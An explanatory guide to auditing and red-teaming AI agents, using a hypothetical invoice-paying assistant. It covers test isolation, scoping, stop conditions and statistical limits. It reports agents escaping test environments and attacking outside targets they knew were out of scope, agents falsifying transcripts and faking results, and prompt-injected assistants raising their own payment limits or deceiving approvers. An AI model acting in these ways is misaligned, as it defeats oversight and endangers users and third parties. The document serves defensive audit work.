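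Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested offline may fail at something it could help an attacker do. An audit that relied on that failure would underestimate C, the set of things the system can do. This is a good reason to give the model the tools and documents an attacker would find online, which testers can often copy into the environment in advance, but a weaker reason to let it send messages to strangers.

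AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and has chosen to continue with tighter controls. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, says that AISI could now resume most of its evaluations, with monitoring during each run and stricter limits on internet access. Teams have to justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default.

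This seems the better policy if testers start offline. They can't decide how much isolation a model needs until they know how good it is at breaking out, which may be what the test is meant to measure. An offline test gives them a first estimate at less risk to outsiders. If the model finds unknown flaws in well-protected software, they have good reason not to connect it to anything they don't control.

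The owner of an invoice assistant has an easier decision, because a replica of the assistant doesn't need internet access. The owner is also likely to test a public model with its safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and OpenAI says its production review system would have flagged many of its agents' dangerous actions. Both are the developers' own judgements, made after the events. The extra test with safeguards off needs the stricter environment.

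### Rules of engagement

Before a penetration test, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, how and when, and what would make them stop. In a test of an AI agent, the rules must also cover the agent, because it may choose targets that no tester would have chosen. For the replica of the invoice assistant, the rules might include the following.

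- The testers may send email to the replica from invented suppliers' addresses.
- The assistant may use the replica's mail, supplier records and payment service, and nothing else.
- Neither the testers nor the assistant may contact a real supplier or use a credential that the testers did not plant.
- The testers must stop if the assistant reaches any outside system, and a named employee can stop the test at any time.

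Testers need to tell the agent which rules apply to it. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. But some of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and went ahead anyway, so testers also need technical limits to enforce the rules.

Agents also need a permitted way to give up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. AISI is now adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Some tests are hard because nobody knows whether a solution exists. For those, the instructions could tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable.

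### Verified isolation and stop conditions

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false. Someone could have discovered this by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Testers should do this before every run, and should also try to get out through each shared service. OpenAI's technical report recommends repeating such checks continuously, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. It also recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on each other.

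Between runs, testers have to clear every place where an agent can leave something for the next one. Restoring the simulated mailbox isn't enough if the package service still holds an earlier agent's notes.

These checks can't rule out a flaw that nobody knows about, so somebody also has to watch the test while it runs. Irregular says this is hard because agents in a hacking test often do suspicious things, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Reading a sample of transcripts would rarely find them, since a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

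But monitoring an offline test can be much simpler than Irregular suggests. No traffic should leave the environment, so any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop the test, even if the agent's behaviour looks normal. Monitoring is harder when the test allows some internet access, because the monitor must distinguish permitted downloads from attacks. This is another reason to keep the list of permitted sites short.

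A monitoring alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

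AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but by then its agents had been misbehaving for three days, since 25 July. With written stop conditions, OpenAI would not have had to make a judgement call, and AISI needed a monitor that alerted it sooner. After a false alarm, the testers only have to repeat a run, which is a small problem compared with letting misbehaviour continue.

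### Records that others can check

Testers may discover a fault in their environment months after they have reported the results. A commentary in SC Media proposes that they keep a dated record of every run, containing:

- the version of the harness or environment;
- the network access that was actually in force;
- the list of permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguard settings;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
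- a reference to the stored evidence.

The commentary also suggests two contract terms. The first would require the testing company to tell a customer about any serious fault in an environment the customer's tests had used, even if the company found the fault during somebody else's test. The second would let the customer ask which of its past runs the fault had affected. Both terms would suit the invoice assistant's owner, who has much less influence over a testing company than Anthropic or OpenAI has.

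Agents must not be able to edit the records of their own tests. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined by making it appear that they had run a different command. The changes it saw were small. Testers can guard against such changes by recording network traffic and changes to each service from outside the agent's environment, and comparing those recordings with the transcript.

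Outsiders also need access to the evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases of AI agents faking results, getting out of test environments or doing things their users didn't want. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Few owners could offer that much access to a model they only rent, but they can keep their own logs for long enough. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incidents, from April, until late July. If it had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it would have had no record of those incidents.

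## Writing the scope and stating what the results prove

Good logs show what the testers did. Anyone relying on the audit also needs the scope, which records what the testers agreed to try and within which limits. The owner and the auditor should settle the scope before testing starts, while neither knows the results.

### A scope for the invoice assistant

The scope begins with the exact configuration: the model version, its instructions and filters, the tools and tokens it can use, and the payment service's settings. In this example, the payment service enforces the $500 limit and the daily limit of four payments, but leaves the assistant to check that an employee has approved each payment.

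The owner then lists the authorised outcomes and who may ask for them.

- Anyone may email the assistant and cause it to look up an invoice.
- A supplier may learn when the company plans to pay that supplier's own invoices.
- Finance staff may ask about any invoice.
- The assistant may pay an invoice of up to $500, at most four times a day, after a named employee has approved the payee, the account number and the amount.

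A list of purposes is not enough, because an agent can pursue an authorised goal by unauthorised means. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a law firm's account of its own tests of agents, retells a news story about an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book earlier than the gym allowed. When a class was full, it cancelled another member's hold, which moved its own user up the waiting list.

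The owner therefore also lists prohibited outcomes, which count as failures whatever the route.

- Money reaches an account that no named employee has approved.
- An outsider learns one supplier's prices, or a supplier learns another's.
- The assistant changes its own limits or permissions, or obtains new credentials.
- The assistant edits or deletes supplier records without an employee's approval.
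- An employee uses the assistant to read mail that the employee couldn't open directly.

The scope has two lists of permissions, one declared by the owner and one compiled by the auditor from inspecting the running system. For this assistant, the lists differ on the leftover tool that can raise the payment limit, the token that opens every mailbox, and the power to change supplier records. ZwillGen often finds such gaps when it first maps an agent's tools and permissions.

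The scope also describes the attackers.

| | Outsider | Malicious employee |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Payments into the outsider's account, or a rival's prices | Payments into the employee's account, or colleagues' mail |
| Access | Sends email and reads the replies | Types requests to the assistant, but can't approve payments |
| Knowledge | Whatever the company publishes | Suppliers' names, usual amounts and the approval procedure |
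| Budget | Three days to develop an attack, then 300 emails | Three days to develop an attack, then 100 requests |

The testers playing these attackers also get the assistant's instructions and a diagram of its software, and the report has to mention this help.

There are three sets of tests.

1. **The model alone.** Testers show the model hostile emails, along with the assistant's instructions and tools that do nothing. This is a cheap way to find promising attacks. Testers should still try some of the failures on the whole assistant, where they may work.
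2. **The connected assistant.** Testers attack a replica with invented suppliers, and judge each attempt by the final state of the payment service, the mailboxes and the supplier records.
3. **The ordinary software.** Testers look for exposed settings pages, outdated components and stray tokens. They also try to get round the payment limits by requesting $500.01, a fifth payment in a day, or two payments at the same moment. If the company runs two copies of the assistant, they check whether both share one daily count.

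A finding is any prohibited outcome that either attacker causes within the budget, even once. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, treats one success as only a possible sign of a vulnerability and suggests further tests to see whether the result recurs. Repeating the attack helps estimate how often it works, but a company that can't recover a stolen payment has good reason to count the first success as a finding.

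Any permission the auditor found that the owner hadn't declared is also a finding, even if no attacker used it. The auditor separately lists attempts that the payment service blocked and mistakes that no attacker caused.

Finally, the scope lists what the testers will leave out, and why.

- Stolen administrators' passwords, because the company's ordinary penetration test covers them.
- Theft of the model's weights, because only the developer can check its own storage.
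- Deceiving the employees who approve payments, because the owner doesn't want staff tested.

The rules of engagement are attached to the scope.

### A finding that needs all three questions

Suppose a tester playing the outsider sends an email that gets the assistant to raise its own payment limit from $500 to $50,000, but no money moves. An audit that covered only one of the three questions would probably miss this.

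An auditor who checked the assistant only against rules about lookups and payments would have no reason to test anything else, and every test would pass. An auditor who only listed what the assistant can do would find the leftover tool, but wouldn't know that a stranger's email could trigger it. Testers who only acted as outside attackers wouldn't know the tool existed and would watch the thief's account for money. If one of their emails raised the limit, they would record the attack as a failure.

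In the combined audit, the testers try the tool because it is on the list of permissions, and their email shows that a stranger can use it. Because changing limits is banned, this counts as a finding before the company loses anything. Without the ban, the next successful theft could cost $50,000 instead of $500.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the owner deletes the leftover tool and restricts the token and the supplier records. The testers then send their 300 emails, and none causes an unapproved payment. If each email independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

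(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true rate were above 1%, a test like this would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore report an upper limit of about 1% per email, at 95% confidence. For *n* failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The emails have to be different. If the testers sent 30 copies of each of ten emails, and the assistant responded the same way to every copy of an email, they would effectively have run only ten trials, and the upper limit would be 26%.

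The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same throughout, which isn't true while an attacker is learning from failures. This is why the testers spend three days developing an attack, then stop changing their method and use it to write 300 new emails. The 1% limit applies only to that kind of attack on that configuration, and another kind might work half the time.

If 1,000 hostile emails of this kind arrive each month, a 1% success rate would mean about 10 unapproved payments a month, or $5,000 at $500 each. At that rate, chance would produce 15 or more in about one month in twelve. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out losses of this size. The testers would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row to bring the upper limit down to one unapproved payment a month, and about 36,000 to bring it down to one a year.

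The result for the malicious employee is weaker. After 100 failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3% per request. An employee who could make 20 attempts before anyone noticed might have up to a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a payment limit proves

The payment service refuses any payment above $500 and allows at most four payments a day. The assistant therefore can't pay out more than 4 × $500 = $2,000 a day, even if an attacker controls the model completely. NCC Group's method of treating the model as the attacker produces this kind of limit.

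The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits like these, placed outside the agent's reasoning where no text can override them. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* also recommends restricting an agent's access to data and tools to limit the damage from a "rogue action", which is an action the user didn't intend.

The $2,000 figure holds only if the payment service counts correctly and the assistant has no other way to spend money or change the limits. The second assumption was false until the owner deleted the leftover tool. A very capable model might also find a flaw in the payment service. The figure covers only payments, not the damage from leaked prices or deleted records.

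The limit is also per day, so losses over a 30-day month could reach $60,000, 12 times the $5,000 from the attack test. If the company checks its bank statement once a week and stops the assistant when something looks wrong, it can lose at most $14,000 before the check. The auditor should therefore find out how quickly the company would notice a theft.

An auditor wants both figures because they help with different decisions. The attack test gives the owner an idea of what known attacks might cost in an ordinary month, but somebody could invent a better attack tomorrow. The payment limit would still hold, so the owner can use it to ask whether the company could survive losing $14,000. To choose between two models, the owner needs the attack test, because the limit can't help with that decision.

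### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor could learn about the payment limit by asking the owner, reading the payment service's settings, or trying to make a fifth payment. The report would give the same $2,000 figure in each case, but the reader should trust it most if the auditor tried the payment.

Brundage and colleagues similarly grade audits of frontier AI developers using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much the auditor can see and how much they have to take on trust.

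| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; sees a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; can remove all safeguards; sees logs and decision records and interviews staff | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; secret systems | $1 million or more |
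| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; can examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

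At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Limited continuous monitoring also begins at this level. AAL-3 greatly expands that monitoring and requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is trying to cheat, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

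Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

A higher assurance level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor.

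An audit at these prices makes no sense for the owner of an invoice assistant, because even the cheapest would cost as much as the owner would lose in 150 days of uninterrupted theft at $2,000 a day. But any auditor can use the same basic idea by stating where the evidence for each conclusion came from. For example, an auditor might state that they tested the payment limit themselves, read the approval records, and relied on the developer's word about how it protects the model's weights.

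### When a conclusion lapses

An audit of the assistant could become inaccurate within days if someone adds a tool. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on and the changes that would require a new review. Under their proposal, an important change would automatically suspend or downgrade the certificate.

They also want auditors to check different things at different intervals. An auditor might review once or twice a year how a company makes safety decisions, review each new model at release, and use software to monitor configuration changes continuously. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit.

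For the invoice assistant, different changes affect different conclusions.

| Change | Upper limit of 1% per email | Upper limit of $2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Lapses | Holds, unless the new model can break into the payment service |
| The owner edits the instructions or filters | Lapses | Holds |
| The owner adds a tool or token | Lapses | Lapses until someone checks that the addition can't spend money or change the limits |
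| The owner raises the payment limit to $1,000 | Holds, but each theft can cost twice as much | Becomes $4,000 |
| Attackers invent a new method | Holds only for the old method | Holds |

If the auditor reported only that "the assistant is secure", almost any of these changes would put the whole conclusion in doubt. If the report states separate conditions, the auditor has to repeat the attack tests after a model update, but not the tests of the payment service.

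The owner may not know when the model has changed, since someone else runs it. Brundage and colleagues mention software that checks the interface customers use for changes in the model's "fingerprint". The owner could also rerun the model-only tests every night on the same emails. A sudden change in the results would be a good reason to ask the developer what had changed, although unchanged results wouldn't prove that the model was the same.

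### What current guidance asks for

OWASP recommends that a scope specify which models and systems the testers will examine, which kinds of tests they will run, and what they will leave out. It also recommends explicit success criteria. According to OWASP's summary of NIST's generative AI profile, testers should also consider the stage of the system's life, where the risk comes from, and whether it concerns the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem.

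OWASP also publishes an *AI Testing Guide*. Its first version came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide contains 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. They include indirect prompt injection and limits on agents' behaviour, but also bias, toxic output and explainability. A catalogue like this can help an auditor notice an omission, but the owner still has to decide which tests matter for an assistant that pays invoices.

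NIST was still gathering views on agent security in early 2026, and Anthropic responded to its request for information in March. The Frontier Model Forum's June brief, which cites that response, describes controls for the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools, but doesn't list what a test scope should contain. The Forum says many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing.

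Sources agree less about how much to include. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, by the security practitioner devansh, recommends a scope of 10 to 20 pages that covers everything from training data to cloud storage, with test cases for every item on OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications. OWASP advises newcomers to start small, with the systems that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data. OWASP's advice suits the owner of one invoice assistant better, provided the scope still covers everything the assistant can reach, including cloud storage if the assistant has a token for it.

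Another difference is how closely to prescribe the tests. In some of its tests, ZwillGen gives the agent an objective, blocks the obvious route and watches what happens next. The agent might ask for help, stop, or treat the block as a technical problem to solve. A list of specific attacks could miss this behaviour because the tester would already have chosen the route. But fixed test cases are easier to repeat after a repair, so the auditor needs both kinds of test.

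It is better to agree on the attackers, at least in outline, before signing the contract. OWASP's quick-start steps and the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* both put objectives and scope before threat modelling. If the owner signs once the objectives and scope are set, the parties may fix the price and the number of days before anyone has described the attacker. Testers imitating an attacker with a month to work would then have only the time the contract allowed.

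The guidance is weakest on numbers. OWASP recommends repeating an attack because a model's answers vary, and gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. If a tester stopped after 15 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 18%. The nine-part outline in devansh's playbook covers tools and contacts, but not the attacker's budget or the changes that would invalidate the results.

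Google's self-assessment for agents asks seven yes-or-no questions, including whether the owner has tested the agent against prompt injection. An owner who tested it with three emails and one who used 3,000 could both answer yes. The questions can do little more than start a conversation, which is how Google presents them.

OWASP's proposed measures of a successful test include the number of vulnerabilities found, though it adds that the real measure is whether the test covered the agreed uses and attack scenarios. Counting vulnerabilities would make a good test of a secure assistant look like a failure and would reward testers for reporting one flaw as several.

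### Who sets the objective

There is a strong case for letting the owner set the objective, because only the owner can say what the assistant is for. OWASP suggests that testers talk to risk managers about how much risk the organisation will accept, or to the system's owners about what matters most to them. For example, an owner who has paid for a custom model may worry most that someone will steal it.

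But the owner also wants a good result. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors must be free to choose their own methods, measures and criteria for success, and to widen the scope when they discover something important. Otherwise, a company could technically keep its promises with a narrow audit that leaves serious risks unexamined.

Payment makes this worse, because an auditor who relies on the client for next year's contract has a reason not to ask awkward questions, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They discuss funding audits through insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy instead, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about how well they work.

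Giving the auditor complete control would create other problems. Auditors sell their time, so they can profit from a scope larger than the owner needs. They could also change the criteria halfway through to turn any disappointing result into a finding.

It is probably best for the owner to decide what the assistant is authorised to do, and for the auditor to decide how to attack it, how many attempts to make and what counts as success. The auditor can also add prohibited outcomes that the owner left out. If the owner refuses to include something, the auditor records the refusal and the owner's reason. Brundage and colleagues go further when a company refuses access without a good reason, and want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

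They also want auditors to register their questions, measures and success criteria before testing. Auditors can still change the scope afterwards if they date and explain every change and report the original tests separately from those added later.

How much say the auditor needs over what gets tested depends on who will rely on the report. An owner who wants private advice about prompt injection can reasonably pay for only that. But if the owner plans to show the report to suppliers or an insurer, the auditor needs to be able to insist on testing the payments too.

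### How exclusions can mislead

A true statement about an audit's results can mislead if it omits the scope. Suppose the owner's website says, "Independent testers attacked our assistant 300 times and never obtained an unapproved payment." If the scope excluded deceiving the employees who approve payments, the statement is still true, but only people who read the full report would know about the exclusion.

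That exclusion is common in ordinary penetration tests, and devansh lists social engineering of employees among the things a scope might leave out. It matters more for an AI assistant, because the assistant itself can deceive employees. A hidden instruction in an email might cause it to present a false invoice for approval, with a note that the details match earlier payments. If an employee approves the invoice, the assistant pays it. The website's claim would still be true after the theft, because no *unapproved* payment occurred.

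ZwillGen has seen related failures in its own tests. An agent can describe an action too narrowly when it asks for approval, or split a serious action into steps that each look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that some approval steps may give only the illusion of oversight, because people click through them without paying attention.

Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to explain why anything was excluded, for example because the auditor lacked money or access, or because a risk didn't apply. They also suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. Under that rule, the auditor could have refused to endorse the sentence on the website.

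A fairer summary would put the exclusion next to the result:

> We sent the assistant 300 different emails of one kind, and none caused an unapproved payment. At 95% confidence, the success rate for this kind of email is below about 1%. We did not test whether an email could lead the assistant to deceive the employees who approve payments, because the owner asked us not to. Even if an attacker controlled the model completely, the payment service would limit losses to $2,000 a day, and we tested that limit ourselves. The email result no longer applies if the model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions change. The payment limit needs retesting if the tools, permissions or payment settings change.

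This is less useful to the owner's sales staff, but a supplier or an insurer could read it and know what to ask about next.
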